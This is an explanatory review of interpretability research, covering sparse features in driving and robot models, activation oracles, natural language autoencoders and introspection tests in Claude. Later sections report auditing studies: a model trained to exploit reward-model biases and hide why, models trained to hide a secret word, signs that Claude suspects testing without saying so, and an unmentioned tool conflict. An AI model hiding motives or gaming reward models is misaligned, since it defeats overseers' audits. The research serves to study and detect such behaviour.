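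In one example, turning a traffic light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path went from driving on to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. But the editor sometimes made changes the researchers hadn't asked for. In one failed edit, it warped the scene and deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign, so a feature that changed may have been responding to something other than the sign.

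To test whether the planner used these features to brake, the researchers raised them one at a time in other scenes. If a feature had become stronger when the light turned red, raising it should make the car brake more. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, and the correlation between a feature's response to the light change and its effect on braking was 0.172.

The relationship is weak. Squaring the correlation gives 0.03, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. The effect went in the wrong direction in 39 per cent of cases, and the 61 per cent agreement may overstate the relationship because some agreement is expected by chance. If 70 per cent of the features became stronger after an edit and 70 per cent increased braking when raised, the two directions would match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58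 per cent of the time even if they were unrelated.

Some of the mismatch may come from the test. The researchers raised each feature in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active, and those scenes may not have contained anything to brake for. Several features may also have to change together, as they do when a light turns red.

Individual features could still control the planner well. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes, by 0.7 standard deviations on average at the highest strength. But this feature belongs to the cluster for driving straight at speed, so an engineer who named it from its cluster would probably have expected it to make the car go faster.

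### Using the features to choose a path

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to improve the planner's choice among its 50 paths. They trained a small additional network, called an adapter, to predict how far off the planner's estimate of each path's error was. The planner then chose again using the corrected estimates.

| What the adapter received about the scene | Reduction in path error |
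|---|---|
| Sparse features | 3.44% |
| Output of a new encoder of the same size, trained with the adapter | 2.86% |
| Raw activations | 2.74% |

The raw activations gave 80 per cent of the improvement, so most of it came from adding an adapter. The planner's average path error was 1.40 metres. The whole improvement was about 5 centimetres, and the advantage of sparse features over raw activations was about 1 centimetre. With the sparse features, the chosen path ranked 15.6th out of 50 on average, compared with 16.7th before.

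The autoencoder computes the sparse features from the activations, so the features contain no information that the activations lacked. At best, they make some of that information easier for a small network to use. A gap of 1 centimetre could also change if the researchers repeated the training with different random starting weights.

### Sparse features in robot arms

Researchers have done more with sparse features in models that control robot arms than in driving models. These vision-language-action (VLA) models receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the white mug on the plate", and output the arm's movements. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of two such models, π0.5 and OpenVLA.

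The researchers inspected 120 randomly chosen features and could interpret 95 of them. A feature can be easy to interpret even if it responds only to one scene, such as an office with a chessboard. So they separated general features, which respond to the same kind of event in many recordings, from memorised ones, which respond to a particular recording or scene. They labelled 30 features by hand for each training dataset and used a simple classifier to sort the rest.

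| Model and training data | Share of features classed as memorised |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one set of simulated table-top tasks | 99.6% |
| π0.5, a wider set of simulated tasks | 97.4% |
| π0.5, real robots in varied places | 89.2% |

The share fell as the data became more varied. Neither driving study sorted its features this way, though Motzkus and Bernhard penalised dictionaries whose features made it easy to identify the recording. A feature named "junction" might respond mainly to one junction that appears many times in the data, and its strongest examples would still seem to support the name.

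Swann and colleagues also steered the robots in closed-loop simulation, where each movement changed what the model saw next. One general feature was normally active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp. When they kept its activation high, the arm went to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Another was active while the arm carried an object. Raising it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where in one task it pushed a basket out of the way. Each effect appeared in all three tasks they tried.

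These demonstrations are better than those in either driving study because the behaviour fits the feature's name and lasts through a whole task. But they are selected examples, and the researchers report that many features with clear meanings had little or unpredictable effect when steered, much like the braking features in the driving planner. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) likewise advises against assuming that features in robot models will be perfectly separated.

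Steering has also worked on a physical robot arm. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports controlling the arm's speed and direction of movement through internal directions taken from the model's own weights, not from a sparse autoencoder.

### Forecasts or descriptions

Features for a car ahead, a red light or a fast straight road describe the present. On the evidence so far, the gripper feature does too, since the camera can see when the gripper is above an object. *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of a motion forecaster, found a feature that came a little closer to a prediction. The feature's strongest examples all showed left turns, and raising it shifted the forecast paths to the left in randomly chosen scenes. But the network also received each vehicle's past movement,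 so the feature may have responded to vehicles that had already begun to turn.

Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, tried to separate the two kinds of feature in seven robot models. They called a feature reactive if it described the current situation and predictive if it gave evidence about later states or actions. One of their measures compares a feature's direction d with the model's activations y at later moments:

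future consistency = average over active moments of the highest cos(d, yₜ₊δ), for δ from 1 to H

Here cos is cosine similarity, t is a moment when the feature is active, and H is the number of steps ahead the researchers looked. They combined this measure with six others, including how well the feature predicted the robot's next actions, and trained a classifier on features they had labelled by hand.

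In the three models that go directly from images to actions, at most 1.2 per cent of features counted as predictive. LingBot-VA predicts the future scene before acting, and the figure for the activations representing that scene was 53.2 per cent. This difference is expected, because those activations are an explicit prediction. It suggests that the direct models contain few predictive features, or few that this method can find.

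However, a feature can score well on the consistency measure even if it only describes the present. A table in view now will usually still be in view a moment later, so a feature that describes the table can also point towards future activations. Mai and colleagues call their labels weak and their evidence associative. They did not test whether removing the predictive features changed how the robots acted.

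The newest driving study does not settle the question either. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) examined three research models that predict how a scene will develop and also produce driving actions. Each unit in the study's dictionary is a block of up to four directions, which suits concepts that a single direction describes badly. The blocks explained 67 per cent of the variance on one dataset, compared with 59 per cent for ordinary features, but each block can use four numbers where an ordinary feature uses one.

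The researchers compared the units with labels for 300 images. The labels covered cars, roads and traffic lights, whether a car was ahead or in the same lane, and whether it was moving, all of which describe the scene at that moment. Changing selected blocks prevented at-fault collisions in simulation, but only in two scenes, which the researchers had picked from the data used for fitting.

Tao and colleagues also checked which earlier driving studies other people could readily repeat. By 17 November 2026 they had found public code and dictionaries for the single-camera planner, but not for GTRS or iPad. All the planners in these studies are research models. The single-camera planner was trained on Waymo's recordings, but this is not evidence about the features inside Waymo's own software.

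To show that a driving model has a feature for an expected cut-in, researchers would need pairs of scenes in which a neighbouring car has the same position and speed but changes lane in only one. The feature should be more active in that scene before the car starts to move over. A feature for flashing indicators would also pass this test, so the researchers would have to check that the feature responds to other signs too, such as a closing gap in the next lane. They could then silence the feature in a closed-loop test and see whether the model brakes later. None of the driving studies reports a feature that has passed these tests.

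## Does translating activations into sentences read them or invent?

A list of active features doesn't show how the features relate to each other. If a driving model has active features for a lorry, a car in the next lane and a lane change, either vehicle could be about to change lanes. A sentence would make clear which one. Someone also has to name each feature, and the list leaves out any concept that has no feature in the dictionary.

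Researchers have begun training language models to translate activations into sentences. The main experiments use activations from other language models rather than driving planners. But a translator with wide general knowledge can write a plausible sentence about almost anything, whether or not the activation contains that information.

### Questions for an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine, the target. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own early activation h:

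h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The added part is always as long as h, so only the direction of v matters.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three tasks.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the words before or after the activations |
| Yes-or-no questions | 336,000 | Judge, for example, whether a text is positive, true or in the past tense |
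| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | Answer questions about instructions the target received, such as to act like a pirate |

To test the oracles on something new, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Other researchers had trained each version to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues told each version to reveal its word, recorded its activations as it read this demand, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the target followed instructions hidden in encoded text. The oracle recovered the instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method, but carefully prompting the target worked better than both.

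The demand contained no clue to the secret word, and always guessing the same one of the 20 words would be right for only 5 per cent of the models. The oracle was right about one time in five, so it must have got some of its answers from the activations, but most of its answers were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, and it often answers even when its confidence is low, so someone who doesn't already know the word can't tell which answers are right.

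### Knowing the text and guessing the rest

Most questions are easier to answer without reading the activations closely. If a translator can infer that the target's input was about the United States, it can name the dollar from its own knowledge. That answer would be correct but wouldn't show whether the target had represented the dollar. Information is privileged here if a researcher can get it from the target's internals but not from its input or its answers.

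In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether translators provide information that a model couldn't get from the original text alone. They used six standard sets of questions about facts such as currencies and athletes' sports. One translator, trained to answer questions about the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, was right 64 per cent of the time on average. An ordinary copy of Llama that received the original text and no activations also scored 64 per cent. With another model, Ministral, the translator scored 61 per cent and the text-only copy scored 68 per cent.

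The translator in this comparison never received the text directly, so Li and colleagues checked whether it could have recovered the text from the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. Llama's average over the six sets was again 64 per cent. High scores on these questions therefore show that the activations preserve the input, which was already accepted.

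A better test needs facts that the target model has learned and the translator hasn't. Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained target models on their biographies. In the first version of the data, the facts fitted the names, so a person with an Egyptian name was likely to come from Egypt. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts between people, and in the third, both the people and the facts were fantasy. The translator was not trained on any of the biographies. The table shows how often it gave the right country.

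| Facts the target had learned | Translator with activations | Ordinary model with the text only |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Facts shuffled between people | 3% | 2% |
| Fantasy facts | 0% | 0% |

The translator was apparently guessing facts from the names, so its score of 72 per cent does not show that it read them from the activations. When given activations from a target model trained on shuffled facts, it produced answers that matched the original facts better than the ones the target had learned.

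The translator may not be the only cause of the zeros. A target can have learned a fact without representing it every time it processes the person's name, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that simple probes recovered only 25 per cent of such facts in a related dataset. But Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment, using a translator that had learned the fantasy facts and a target that had not. If the translator had only been reading the target's activations, it should have scored zero. Instead, it gave the favourite food from the fantasy facts 45 per cent of the time and the country 12 per cent. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so the lower score could be luck, but even a lucky guess used fantasy vocabulary that the target had never learned.

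Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test. Their training raised the accuracy of oracles for three open models from about 5 to 14 per cent, though the oracles still failed to recover most of the facts. Better training therefore seems to help translators extract something the text doesn't contain.

### Who made the prediction?

A translator can also read the activations correctly and then add an inference that the model didn't make. In its post about activation oracles, Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user, but not that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationality might infer it from those facts.

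This is a serious problem for anyone looking for implicit predictions. Suppose a driving model's activations represent a shrinking gap and a drifting wheel, and an oracle reports that the other car is about to cut in. The driving model may have made that prediction, or the oracle may have inferred it from the gap and the wheel. Karvonen and colleagues' training makes the second possibility more likely, because about half of the context-prediction examples train the oracle to predict the words that come next. The same doubt applied to the probes that predicted later words, but less strongly, because a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, while an oracle can reason as well as a language model.

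*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) agrees that oracles are hard to evaluate because they can potentially reconstruct the text, and finds faults in both the hidden-instruction data and the context-prediction task. It proposes training on better conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but expects the largest gains from improving the task that needs no labels.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, that simple rewording of the questions also moved the scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle was asked why Claude had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, and it confidently invented a story about users choosing a memorable brand name.

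### Translating there and back

A question can suggest its own answer, and researchers can only ask about things they have thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore developed a method that works without questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both based on the target. The verbaliser turns a single activation h into a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

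loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns in the usual way, from the difference between its output and the original activation. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because words, unlike weights, cannot be adjusted by small amounts. It writes descriptions, and training makes those that lead to a better reconstruction more likely.

Untrained copies wrote nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this training, the NLAs explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80 per cent.

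The two models could have developed a private code in which the choice of words carried information unrelated to their meaning. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The summaries did influence the style of the descriptions. The researchers asked Opus 4.5 to list what a language model must be "thinking about" in order to predict the next words, and they acknowledge that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. An NLA therefore tends to describe an activation as a set of expectations about the coming text, and that phrasing is not itself evidence that the target model has such expectations.

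### A rabbit and a white jacket

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried their method on the carrot couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that this newer model also chooses the rhyme before starting the second line.

To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but it shows that the words in the description corresponded to something Claude used.

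The same description, which had correctly identified a hidden plan, also included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" as if quoting the prompt, but the prompt contained nothing like it.

Such inventions are common. The researchers had another model extract statements about the input text from many descriptions and check them. General themes were right more often than specific details. For example, a passage about Korean historical records led the NLA to name a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers recommend relying on themes and repetition, which is sensible but favours vague statements. An engineer usually needs a specific prediction, such as "the car on the left will change lanes before the junction", rather than "a car may change lanes".

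### Why a false statement can survive

As the NLAs trained, their reconstructions improved, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat. An invented activation with two entries shows how this can happen. Let the first entry represent rain and the second a shrinking gap to the car on the left, and suppose the average activation is (0, 0). On a wet road with a shrinking gap, the activation is (4, 2), and the verbaliser writes:

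"Heavy rain. The silver car on the left is about to cut in."

The reconstructor turns "heavy rain" into (4, 0) and "about to cut in" into (0, 1), because cut-ins in its training data usually came with a shrinking gap. It ignores "silver". The rebuilt activation is (4, 1), with a squared error of 1. Guessing the average would give an error of 4² + 2² = 20, so the description explains 1 − 1/20 = 95 per cent of the activation.

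The activation contains nothing about the car's colour, but training doesn't penalise the word "silver", because removing it wouldn't change the score. The false forecast of a cut-in is a worse problem, because it improves the reconstruction even though the activation represents only a shrinking gap. Without the forecast, the rebuilt activation would be (4, 0), and the score would fall to 80 per cent.

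Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of both effects when they deleted single statements from real descriptions. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction most on average, but deleting false statements related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to tell whether any particular statement was true.

They could check those statements against the text. Nobody can do the same for statements about what Claude expected or suspected, so the error rate for these, the most interesting statements, is unknown.

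### Descriptions as leads

NLAs have still been useful when researchers could confirm a description by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, which might have explained the Russian. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

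In another case, Claude used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool, implicitly predicting the tool's answer, and attribution graphs independently supported this.

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help to uncover a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide why. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with an NLA found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data. Auditors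 with other tools found it less than 3 per cent of the time.

This result is good evidence that NLAs help auditors, but weaker evidence that they read activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the Haiku model, so its weights already reflected training on the Oxford documents. It sometimes named the study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" It may have got the study from the activation, or from its own training, as Li and colleagues' translator did with the fantasy facts. The distinction hardly matters to an auditor, since either would expose what the model had learned, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know what the model was computing at a particular moment.

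Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. These signs appeared in 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The rate rose when researchers steered Claude towards thinking it was in a test and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic, which suggests that the measure tracks something real. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that Claude believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time. They counted a conversation if any of 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Even if each description had only a one in a thousand chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5 per cent of conversations would be counted wrongly (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

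### Asking the model itself

Researchers can avoid using a second model by asking the target model about its own activations. The target might still infer a plausible answer from the text of the conversation. To rule this out, researchers need to put something into the activations that the text doesn't mention.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who also worked on the rhyming experiments, published such a test in October 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the method concept injection. Lindsey planted the activation pattern for a concept while a model was running, told the model that this might happen, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In control runs with nothing planted, the false-alarm rate was close to zero.

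The low false-alarm rate matters as much as the detections, because a model that always reported a concept would detect every planted one. Claude evidently has some access to its own activations, but it missed about four concepts in five even under the best conditions. A planted concept is an unusual disturbance, so noticing one doesn't show that Claude can report the subtler predictions it makes in ordinary use.

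### The part that Claude can report

To explain why a model can report some of its activations and not others, Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) proposed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude can report mainly from a small set of representations that it also uses for deliberate reasoning. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain, in which a person becomes aware of information when it enters a small workspace that many parts of the brain can use. Dehaene and Naccache (2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*) questioned the Anthropic team while the paper was being revised, and some of the revisions responded to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

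They found the set with a tool called the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it turns an activation hₖ from layer k into a score for every token, but it first applies a correction:

scores = W Jₖ hₖ, where Jₖ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₖ

The derivative measures how much a small change at layer k changes the final layer, either at the same token or at a later one. If raising an entry by 0.1 raises a final entry by 0.3 in one text and 0.1 in another, the slopes are 3 and 1, and the average is 2. The researchers averaged over 1,000 texts, which picks out directions that make Claude more likely to say a word, now or later, in general rather than in one particular text.

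Every token in the vocabulary has such a direction, but typically only about 25 were noticeably active at once in the middle layers. Together, the active directions accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

To find out what this small part does, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before Claude answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, Claude said it had thought of rugby. They also asked questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the spider direction with the one for ant changed the answer from 8 to 6.

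They then built a representation of each concept without using the lens, and split it into parts inside and outside the reportable set. The outside part was much larger, but swapping it had much less effect.

| What the researchers swapped | Target among the top five reports | Answer to the two-step question changed |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the set | 59% | 61% |
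| The part outside the set | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the inside held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The lens is designed to find directions that influence Claude's words, so the effect on reports is partly built in. The two-step questions are more informative because Claude never says "spider" when answering them. The last row suggests that even the outside part works mostly by changing what is inside.

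The set also includes some implicit predictions. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before Claude began the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", Claude wrote "morning light", so the replacement also changed the word before the rhyme.

### Predictions outside the set

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active lens directions at every token, Claude still wrote fluently, and it judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the test.

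In a more precise test, the researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the set. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The lens showed "Spanish" during both tasks, but Claude relied on that representation only to name the author.

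Continuing a text means predicting it, so Claude must have been using information about the language from somewhere else. In two other experiments, Claude's predictions also didn't depend on the reportable set. Claude correctly continued a sentence with an adjective while the lens showed no word for "adjective". It also continued passages of fixed-width lines and broke each line at about the right place, which requires some estimate of the line's length. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks, but the lens had shown no numbers, so there was little for the swap to change. The Spanish experiment is stronger evidence because the word being swapped was in the set.

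A model could therefore report everything in its reportable set honestly and still leave out predictions that affect its output. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might also miss a well-practised form of misbehaviour. Routine driving is a well-practised skill too, so many of a driving model's expectations could affect its output without being reportable, although nobody has tested this. The lens also needs a vocabulary, which a planner that outputs only paths lacks. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that Claude's reportable set consists of words because words are Claude's only output. If they are right, any equivalent in a planner might consist of movements.

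The boundary of the set is also uncertain, because the set may include concepts that the lens can't read. The lens can only show concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers.

Asking about a prediction can also change what the set contains. During ordinary writing, Claude used the line's length without any number entering the set. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions in one passage. The same swap from forties to sixties now changed its answer to 65. Claude's original answer was accurate, but it came from a representation that the question had created.
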